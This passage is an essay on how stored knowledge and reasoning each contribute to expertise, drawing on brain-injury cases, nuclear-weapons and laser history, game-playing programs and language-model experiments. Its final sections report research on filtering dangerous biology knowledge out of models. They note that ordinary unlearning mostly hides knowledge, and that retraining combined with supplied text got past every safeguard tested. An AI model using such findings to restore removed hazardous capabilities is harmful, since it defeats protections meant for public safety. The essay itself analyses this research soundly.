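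Following the same people over time is a partial solution. Scientific American's *Gray Skies* reports a three-year study of 118 private pilots aged 40 to 69, in which flying experience helped offset the effects of age on performance in a simulator. But most research on ageing pilots is cross-sectional, according to *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*. This research consistently finds that older pilots have worse working memory and are less mentally flexible, but the evidence on their problem-solving is mixed.

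Older people have much more trouble when the task is new. Prevratil, Charness and Boot (2024), in *Exploring Deliberate Practice to Reduce Age-Related Performance Differences in a Complex Task*, taught Space Fortress, a complicated video game, to 24 adults with an average age of 71 and 28 with an average age of 19. The younger group scored 1.45 standard deviations higher, so a randomly chosen younger player would beat a randomly chosen older one about 85% of the time. Some of this gap came from strategic mistakes that the older players could perhaps have learned to avoid, and they had probably also played fewer video games.

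The studies of typists, chess players and controllers provide decent evidence that knowledge can make up for some loss of speed and reasoning, but they don't show that it always makes up for the whole loss. If investment theory is right, an older expert would also take longer to replace lost knowledge than a younger one who had performed equally well.

### Frontal-lobe patients with high IQs

Brain injury can cause a much larger and more sudden loss of reasoning than ageing does. For a long time, neurologists were puzzled by patients with frontal lobe damage who managed their lives badly but had normal or even high IQs.

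Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, showed that how intelligent patients appear after frontal lobe damage depends on the test. Their patients had superior IQs on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the test most popular with clinicians, which draws heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge. On tests of fluid reasoning, the same patients scored 20 to 60 points lower. For someone with a Wechsler IQ of 130, which is at about the 98th percentile, a score 20 points lower is at about the 75th percentile and a score 60 points lower is at about the 2nd.

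So, as Hebb had suggested, a person can keep the knowledge that reasoning once helped them acquire after losing much of the reasoning itself.

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) gave three patients with frontal injuries several fairly simple, open-ended tasks to fit into 15 to 30 minutes. All three had scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, but they had severe trouble with these tasks, typically because they spent too long on one and neglected the others. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as causes. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it back to mind later unless something around them prompted it.

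In everyday life, patients like these are disorganised and absent-minded, and they plan badly. A patient might know how to cook every dish in a dinner but still be chopping vegetables when the meat burns.

Difficulty organising one's own work may be a different problem from losing fluid reasoning. Shallice and Burgess's patients struggled despite good intelligence scores, so some of the skill seems to lie outside what those scores measure. But if their intelligence tests relied on learned knowledge, as the Wechsler scale does, the tests could have missed a loss of fluid reasoning. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues found that such a loss entirely explained the poor results of patients with frontal lobe damage on some widely used tests of planning and control. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to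 discover a sorting rule that changes without warning.

Some frontal injuries do not impair reasoning. Lab Manager reports that researchers at University College London gave an advanced version of Raven's matrices to 227 patients with brain tumours or strokes. *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, in Neuroscience News, reports that poor scores were largely confined to patients with damage to the right frontal lobe. A study that groups all frontal patients together will therefore mix people who have lost fluid reasoning with people who have kept it.

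None of this research measured how well the patients did expert work. Their knowledge might have been enough for familiar cases, but not for new ones or for deciding what to do next. That would fit the distinction between Gf and Gc, but it is a guess until somebody tests injured professionals on tasks from their own fields.

### An artist who lost her knowledge of art

To find out what remains of expertise without knowledge, researchers need patients who have lost knowledge but can still reason. *Semantic dementia* damages the front part of the temporal lobes, and people with it gradually lose the meanings of words and their concepts of objects. Early in the disease, they can often still solve nonverbal puzzles. But the disease erodes very basic knowledge and gets steadily worse, so it is a poor model of a capable person who lacks only specialist knowledge.

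Lonni Sue Johnson's case comes closer. She was an American illustrator who had drawn covers for the *New Yorker*, played the viola, flew her own planes and read a lot of history. In 2007, when she was 57, a viral brain infection destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus, which is needed for forming new memories, and much of the surrounding tissue. Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014) tested what she still knew in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*.

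Johnson's overall IQ was 92 and her perceptual reasoning score was 104, where 100 is average. She scored 34 out of 36 for copying a complicated figure, but zero for drawing it from memory ten minutes later. In interviews lasting 90 minutes in total, she couldn't recall a single event from her life before the illness.

Gregory and colleagues then tested her in three everyday subjects and three that she had known well. At first she had to supply each answer herself. Later she chose from three options or, for history, said whether each of 86 famous men had been a US president. The table shows the percentage she got right, averaged over two attempts, alongside the average for healthy people of similar age and education. For art and music, the comparison groups also had similar training.

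| Subject | Johnson, own answers | Comparison group | Johnson, choosing | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logos | 9 | 74 | 57 | 93 |
| Songs for special occasions | 28 | 90 | 63 | 99 |
| Sport | 31 | 91 | 57 | 98 |
| Painters of famous works | 2 | 71 | 41 | 92 |
| Classical composers | 0 | 43 | 36 | 74 |
| US history | 41 | 91 | 72 | 97 |

Her expertise did not visibly protect her knowledge of facts. The only painter she could name was Leonardo da Vinci, and she couldn't identify the composer of any of 61 well-known pieces. Her sound reasoning didn't help much either. Nobody can work out a painter's name from the painting by reasoning alone, but in the multiple-choice art test, one of the two wrong answers was implausible, usually because the painter's style or period didn't fit. If she had ruled it out every time and guessed between the other two, she would have averaged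 31.5 out of 63. She scored 31 on her first attempt but only 21 on her second, which is the average score for guessing among all three.

She still scored slightly above average on the vocabulary part of the Wechsler scale, even though she had lost almost all the knowledge of her own profession that she was tested on. This is an unusually clear case of a standard Gc test failing to measure domain knowledge.

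### Facts and skills

Johnson could still do much of what she had been trained to do. Gregory and colleagues report that she kept making drawings that were recognisably hers, many built around word puzzles. She could sight-read unfamiliar viola music and play it well and expressively, with improvisations that suited the style. She passed five of six tests of music perception, failing only the one that required memory. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* describes evidence that she could even learn new music.

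People can therefore lose facts but keep practised procedures, and quite a lot of artistic and musical skill seems to depend on those procedures. This helps to explain why written tests are a poor guide to such skill. Johnson, for example, would have scored about the same on a written art history exam as people who had never studied the subject.

Gregory, McCloskey, Landau and Zoe Ovans later tested Johnson on facts that people use when they draw, play an instrument, drive or fly. She had kept many of them, so the division isn't quite between facts and actions. *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, in Neuroscience News, reports the researchers' conclusion that knowledge tied to a skill can survive dramatic losses of other knowledge. A pilot needs to know how to avoid a stall, but a violist can play Mozart's music without knowing who wrote it. Some factual knowledge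 may therefore survive because the person learned it as part of a skill.

Evidence from other patients also supports the split between facts and skills. In tests, PM, a professional cellist who also had amnesia after a brain infection, recognised familiar classical pieces about as well as other musicians but had trouble recalling composers' names. Gregory and colleagues point out that the two tests required different kinds of answer, so the format may explain part of the contrast. *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, by Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, reports that all 28 patients with amnesia in the study learned normally to keep a pointer on a moving target. Spared skill is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Johnson, although following a target is far simpler than playing the viola.

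The breadth of Johnson's loss may be unusual. Of 62 earlier studies of memory loss after temporal-lobe damage, only five had tested general knowledge other than famous people and events, so nobody knows how many other patients would have done as badly. Her injury also affected more than her knowledge, as her working memory and processing speed were below average and part of her frontal cortex was damaged. She had presumably been well above average in some of these abilities before the illness, but there are no earlier scores.

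Gregory and colleagues compared her knowledge with that of other professionals, but not her drawing or playing, so she may have kept most of her skill or only enough to impress a listener. Working as an illustrator also requires remembering what the client asked for, which she could no longer do for more than a few moments.

That last difficulty also limits what her case can show about re-deriving lost knowledge. Someone who had lost only their old knowledge could read a textbook, try things out and build on the results. Johnson forgot new facts almost as soon as she learned them, so she could not use her average reasoning ability to rebuild the knowledge the infection had destroyed.

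## Case studies of withheld, missing and lost expertise

People with healthy memories can try to rebuild knowledge they lack, but psychology experiments rarely give them enough time. The best evidence comes from a few historical cases in which trained people spent months or years trying.

### Three physicists and a secret design

In 1964 the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether other countries could design a bomb without access to secrets. It assigned the task to physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967. The name refers to whichever country might get the bomb next.

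The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the project worked. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began it, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could use only open publications, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. Managers kept them away from the weapons designers and made them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that a reaction such as raised eyebrows could not give them a hint.

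The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three, although the physicists worked on it only part-time and put in about three person-years in total. After their last briefing at Livermore, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The government first released the report to the National Security Archive in the 1990s, and it drew a lot of attention in 2003, when the Archive issued a press release about it. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the report's message is that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons.

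The physicists lacked the secrets, but they had doctorates and a large technical literature published since 1945. They also knew that a bomb could be built, which the physicists who designed the first ones at Los Alamos during the war did not. That knowledge is valuable because it shows that a solution is worth looking for, as when a chess player is told that a position contains a forced win. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

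They were therefore in much the same position as the psychologists who had to design a tasting study outside their speciality, except that they had years to work and a good library. Accidental security leaks, at the laboratory or in the open literature, may also have helped them. Their report discusses this possibility, but the censors removed the details, so outsiders can't tell how much any leaks mattered.

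They could probably have finished in less than three years. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and admitted that they could have finished the easier one much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might have chosen it instead.

The result was a design on paper. Nobody built the device, so the skills needed to build it were not tested. According to the National Security Archive, the design apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device. But the shop would first have needed the nuclear material, which the Archive calls the most significant barrier to getting a bomb. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the plants to make this material, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

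The physicists also reached a limit to what they could design by reasoning alone. They thought their bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

### The laser that nobody built from the articles

The sociologist Harry Collins studied attempts to build a working TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The laser was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

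For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and later at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. Two scientists described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

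Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. One of the laser's parts was big and heavy, so a builder who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. That made the wire to the top of the laser too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the part raised on a metal frame, close to the top of the laser. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, so thinking harder about the diagram would not have helped much.

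Even visits often weren't enough, because the successful builders didn't fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of a metal part and gave the impression that it had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed the part roughly to shape, and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that working together could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the most expensive of these lasers cost to equip.

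Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down. Once somebody knows that the length of a wire matters, they can write "Keep this wire short". Scientists also withheld things on purpose because they were competing with each other. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The study therefore can't separate know-how that people couldn't put into words from know-how that they hadn't noticed or didn't want to share. By 1974 a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that was trying to build a laser from it had still begun by telephoning the people who wrote it.

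The study also can't show how long a laboratory would have needed without any help, because a group that got stuck could phone someone, which was much easier than years of trial and error. Collins accepts that a laboratory might even re-invent the laser without the literature. He also says the case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was new and experimental, so the scientists had not learned the relevant skills in their training.

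### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In 1995 two other sociologists, Mackenzie and Spinardi, applied the idea of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without having written it down, to nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they argue that the bomb could be uninvented, contrary to the common view. They agree that textbook physics will survive, but argue that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If those people die without training successors, others would have to go through something like the original invention again.

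Their historical evidence begins with Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague, Edward Teller, not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy it and took longer than the Americans.

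The time the Soviet scientists took doesn't show how much missing skills delayed them, so we can't tell from it whether a written design contains most of what a builder needs. They also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Suppose that producing the plutonium takes four years, and that turning a stolen description into a working design takes one year and can be done at the same time. The project then takes four years even if the description contained the solution to nearly every design problem.

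The British case complicates the argument in a different way. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, so Britain had some of the tacit knowledge, but it was still slow to build its own bomb. Perhaps a few people couldn't bring home skills that were spread among thousands, or perhaps Britain was short of other things. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists nuclear material, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project among the things a country needs, and he calls the list incomplete. Similarly, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats losing tacit knowledge as only one part of permanently dismantling a weapons programme.

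In the Livermore experiment, three newcomers designed a bomb without any contact with weapons designers. This counts against the claim that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, at least for a simple weapon, but it has little bearing on whether building one does. Frank, who edited the project's report, did not believe the secret of the bomb could be passed on in a few pages. He thought most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints.

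Mackenzie and Spinardi say that nothing they found rules out somebody building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts. The Soviet Union and Britain also both eventually built the bomb. The evidence therefore supports the claim that losing the skilled people would delay a future programme, possibly by years, but not the stronger claim that the bomb could be uninvented.

### Recovering Fogbank

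The United States did later lose some of its own weapons know-how. Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American warheads, and its composition and purpose are secret. Workers at a plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. After production stopped, the government dismantled the plant in the 1990s, keeping only a small pilot plant.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish an old type of warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had left. The NNSA considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

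It built a new plant, which opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, but only $22 million went on solving the production problems. The rest was spent on developing a substitute after all ($23 million) and keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay ($24 million).

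A Los Alamos article discussed in Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* traced the trouble to an impurity. The original process had left some of it in the material, and a later step depended on it. The new plant purified the ingredients better, which made the product worse. Once the team understood why, they deliberately added the right amount of the impurity. The retired workers could not have explained this over the telephone because they had never known it. Their knowledge was contained in the procedure and was lost when the new plant improved the purification.

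In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied forgetting the recipe for Fogbank. It said that starting a complex process from scratch is always hard and that the retirements had made it harder. The Center itself argued that the audit showed terrible management rather than a lack of technical expertise. Nukewatch complained that people had used the affair to argue for building new warheads, when the NNSA only had to give Fogbank some priority.

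The dates partly support the critics. The NNSA originally estimated that it would need two years in the new plant to perfect the process. The plant opened in about the spring of 2006, and the NNSA later said that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. So relearning took about as long as planned, and the plant and the programme were both about a year late. But two years is a long time to relearn something the agency had once done routinely, especially since the team had already practised in the pilot plant.

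### What reasoning could replace

In these cases, people found it easier to replace secret written knowledge by reasoning than to replace hands-on know-how. The Livermore physicists could find many of their mistakes by calculation, using published physics and a computer. The laser builders and the Fogbank team had to discover details that no document had identified as important, such as the length of a wire or a trace of impurity. They could recover the know-how, but only through failed attempts that took time and materials.

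The contrast is partly due to different standards of success. The physicists needed only a design that experts judged credible, while Collins's laboratories had to build a laser that worked. The laboratories would probably all have succeeded if a credible drawing had been enough, and the physicists would surely have run into practical problems too if they had needed to build their bomb.

All of these people started with more than their ability to reason. The physicists had doctorates, the laser builders worked in physics laboratories, and the Fogbank team had a pilot plant and the help of national laboratories. The cases show how much trained people can work out from related knowledge, but they provide no evidence about how well an equally clever person who had never studied science would do.

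There are also only four cases, and three of them concern nuclear weapons. People remember them because the results were surprising, whether newcomers succeeded or experienced organisations struggled. Groups that fail and give up seldom leave much of a record. Collins mentions one British group that made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and abandoned it, but the group had started too late to be in his sample. An agency that recovers an old process without difficulty is also unlikely to attract an audit. So we can't tell from these cases how often people succeed in rebuilding lost expertise, or what it typically costs.

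## Machines in which knowledge and reasoning can be varied separately

The physicists and engineers who rebuilt missing expertise still had the rest of their knowledge. Knowledge and reasoning are easier to separate in a computer program. The developer of a chess program can turn off its search without changing its stored knowledge, or give a badly trained program as much search as the hardware allows.

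In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), the computer scientist Allen Newell described a trade-off between *preparation* and *deliberation*. Preparation is the work a system does before a problem arrives, and it produces stored knowledge. Deliberation is the work it does on the problem itself. Newell plotted one against the other and drew curves through the combinations that perform equally well. A chess program with little stored knowledge that examines millions of positions can lie on the same curve as a master who has stored tens of thousands of patterns and examines about 60 positions.

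Knowledge has no fixed share of performance in Newell's chart, because a system can reach the same level with many combinations of knowledge and reasoning. But researchers can measure how far performance falls when they reduce either one.

### Game programs without their search

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search repeatedly follows a promising line of play, uses the network to evaluate the position at the end, and updates its estimates of the moves that led there. Without the search, the program plays the move the network rates highest.

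The table shows how much search adds in five programs. The figures for AlphaGo Zero come from *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), and those for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The last two rows come from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) and *CHSM8* (2026).

| Program | Rating of the network alone | Rating with search | Gain |
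|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess), 400 lines of play per move | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 lines of play per move | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| A self-play chess network from 2026, 100,000 searches per move | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |
| ChessLFM, about 30 times as long per move | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |

AlphaZero and Leela played in the same tournament, but the other rows use different rating scales. If the rating formula holds at such extremes, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. The network alone is still a strong player, since a good amateur, ranked 5-dan on one online Go platform, has an estimated rating of only 2,000 to 2,100.

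These gains do not show how well search would work alone, because the network guides the search and the table includes no program that searches without stored knowledge. With 35 legal moves at every turn, there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four ply, so 100,000 unguided searches would not cover them.

The opposite experiment, replacing search with more knowledge, has worked surprisingly well. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Google DeepMind used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million online games, then trained a network to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once, without working through the opponent's replies. In 2024 it reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess.

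That rating suggests a grandmaster, but the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) calls such networks master-level because of this difference. Stockfish, with the short time limit used to produce the training data, was rated 2711 in the tournament, so the network would score about 9% against it. The network's predictions preserved much, but not all, of what Stockfish had found by searching.

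The network solved 95% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have done this by memorising positions.

Networks without search have improved since. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's newer networks won all five games against a player rated above 2100. That is only one opponent, and the best programs still search. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

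Extra knowledge can beat extra search when the search starts from a weak network. ChessLFM gained 314 points from search, using about 30 times as much time per move. In *CHSM8*, two networks trained on recorded games scored 50 to 70 points higher without search than ChessLFM did with it.

Switching off the search, however, does not fully separate Leela's knowledge from its reasoning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela learns from games in which search chose every move, and that its network learns to predict how much of the search went to each option. The network therefore stores the results of earlier search, much as opening theory stores decades of human analysis. The network also seems to look ahead somewhat internally, although its learned preferences can override the result.

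### An exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, saved copies at different stages of training, and let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move.

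On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computing power (*compute*) in training made up for about 15 times less in search. The combinations that play equally well therefore lie roughly on the curve

(training compute)^1.18 × (search compute) = constant

where 1.18 is the logarithm of 15 to base 10. Suppose one network searches 225 positions per move. A network trained with 100 times as much compute would play about as well while looking at only one, because 225 is 15 × 15.

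Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised by how easily one could replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program is trained once and searches on every move, so heavy training makes more sense if it will play many games.

Training and search can be traded for each other only within limits. A program that already looks at only one position cannot search any less. Each network's performance also levelled off as its search grew, so a badly trained network could not fully compensate by searching longer. Training compute measures effort, and doubling it need not double what a network knows. Few professions are as simple as Hex on a small board, which a program can play perfectly.

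The chess network from 2026 shows the same diminishing returns. The last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches, added only 137 rating points. The developers also trained a much smaller network to copy it. The copy had a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the original reached 3,114 with 10,000. A small network needs less time per search, so the gap would be smaller if both had the same amount of time.

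Developers of language models face a similar choice between using compute to train a model and using it afterwards to draw many answers from the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that a developer who plans to draw many answers should train the model for longer than the usual formulas indicate. However, a language model's stored knowledge is much harder to identify than a Hex program's, because language models are trained on text about nearly everything.

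### Language models in familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got round this by varying how familiar a problem was likely to be. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
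- Half-familiar positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

The models had to name the best move. Pleiss and colleagues scored each answer by how much it worsened the position, in *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn). They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum.

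The main comparison used GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, at two settings for how much reasoning it writes out before answering. The table shows its average losses, some calculated from the percentage reductions that Pleiss and colleagues report. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Positions | Loss with minimal reasoning | Loss with moderate reasoning | Cut | Tokens per position with moderate reasoning |
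|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,400 |
| Half-familiar | 493 | 72 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Unfamiliar | 846 | 299 | 65% | 17,000 |

Losing 12 centipawns a move is good chess, while losing 299 is like giving away a knight on every turn. Even so, reasoning removed nearly two thirds of the loss in unfamiliar positions, where remembered games could have helped very little.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that written-out reasoning mostly amplifies memorisation, because 1,000 tokens of reasoning cut the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and by only 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. Measuring the cut per token made this result almost inevitable. GPT-5 used 17,000 tokens on each unfamiliar position, so even perfect play, a cut of 100%, would have averaged only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning saved about 547 centipawns a move in unfamiliar positions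 and 40 in familiar ones. As with baseball knowledge and reading ability, the apparent interaction between familiarity and reasoning depends on the scale.

The unfamiliar positions were also harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 gave illegal moves in 22% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and in under 1% of those without, so it broke the rules mostly when in check. Illegal moves account for over 40% of its average loss in unfamiliar positions.

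Pleiss and colleagues ran the chess engine Leela for two seconds per position, and its results suggest how much difficulty alone might matter. Its average loss varied from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three kinds of position, a factor of about 14, while GPT-5's loss varied by a factor of about 25. No people took the test, and they would surely play worse on random boards too, so the test can't show whether language models depend on familiarity more than human experts do.

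The other models had little or no chance to reason. Pleiss and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on their lowest reasoning settings, and older GPT models had no such setting. A length limit also cut off 40% of Claude's answers in unfamiliar positions. Without much reasoning, the GPT models' moves in those positions were no better than random legal moves, even when the researchers ignored illegal answers. This is good evidence that their immediate answers depended on familiar patterns, but little evidence of what they could have worked out. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

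Models appear much more capable of solving new problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

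No model can look up the solution to an unsolved problem, so these results rule out the idea that models only retrieve answers. They don't show that a model could solve such problems without knowing much mathematics. A model that has read most of the published literature can combine methods that no single mathematician has mastered, so its success comes partly from knowledge. Pleiss and colleagues leave open whether their chess result applies to fields in which developers train models intensively, and mathematics is one of those fields.

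### Removing a subject from a language model

Three groups have removed a subject from language models during training, each with a different method.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out whole documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered individual tokens, which could remove a phrase about food poisoning from an article about farming and leave the rest.

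Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained the model on all the text but confined its knowledge of biology to a small part of the network. Training on text labelled as biology changed only that part, and the researchers switched it off during training on some of the other texts. After training, they set the parameters in the biology part to zero.

| | Subject removed | Largest model (parameters) | Performance in that subject | Other abilities | Effect of supplying the knowledge in the prompt |
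|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | At chance when the model could not see the answer options | No loss found | Good performance restored |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Near chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects | Not reported |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Much worse at predicting biology text | As if training had used about 5% less compute | Not tested, but they expect it to help |

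*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers in a network, and more of them generally means a more capable model.

Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to a thirtyfold reduction in compute. The effect of filtering grew with model size. Another AI model judged the filtered model's answers to everyday medical questions 10 to 20 times less correct than an unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The sentence is grammatical and sounds medical, but a model trained on any medical text would be unlikely to produce it.

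Filtering out a subject slightly reduced the model's performance on other subjects, by an amount that depended on how closely they were related to it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, filtering out only the biology articles also made the model slightly worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment. One would expect this if fields share knowledge, and it means that a developer can't remove all of a subject without making the model somewhat worse at related ones.

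Retraining tests suggest that the knowledge was missing. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens on the removed subject, and the models still resisted relearning it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model with its biology part deleted needed 350 steps of retraining to catch up with an ordinary model. A model that had gone through a standard unlearning method after normal training needed only 50, so that kind of unlearning seems to hide much of the knowledge instead of destroying it.

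A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. An extra safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous subjects prevented this, but no safeguard worked against retraining combined with supplied text.

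However, O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The result shows that the models could find answers in a text, as a good reader can answer questions about baseball from a page that explains the rules, but not that a page of text restores an expert's ability to plan work or notice what has gone wrong.

The models were also weak reasoners. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on a public four-option test of the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, so they also built stricter versions of the test. Such a model has very little expertise to lose and almost no ability to re-derive it. These experiments therefore establish that filtering removes knowledge, but not how a strong reasoner would cope with the loss.

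### Removing memorised material from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, chose which knowledge to remove from a model based on how the model stores it, regardless of subject. They estimated how much the model's average prediction error over a large amount of text would rise if they slightly changed each component of its weights. Components used for many kinds of text have a large effect on this average, while a component that helps recite one particular passage has a small effect because it matters to so little of the text.

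They then deleted the components with small effects from three layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
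| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Logical reasoning barely declined, and on some tests it improved. This is some of the clearest evidence that language models store facts and general reasoning at least partly in different places. The gap between recalling a fact and reading it in a supplied text also fits the results of *Deep Ignorance*.

The loss in mathematics is more surprising. In one problem, about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A person who had forgotten basic addition facts might make the same mistake, so a task that looks like pure reasoning can depend partly on memorised facts.

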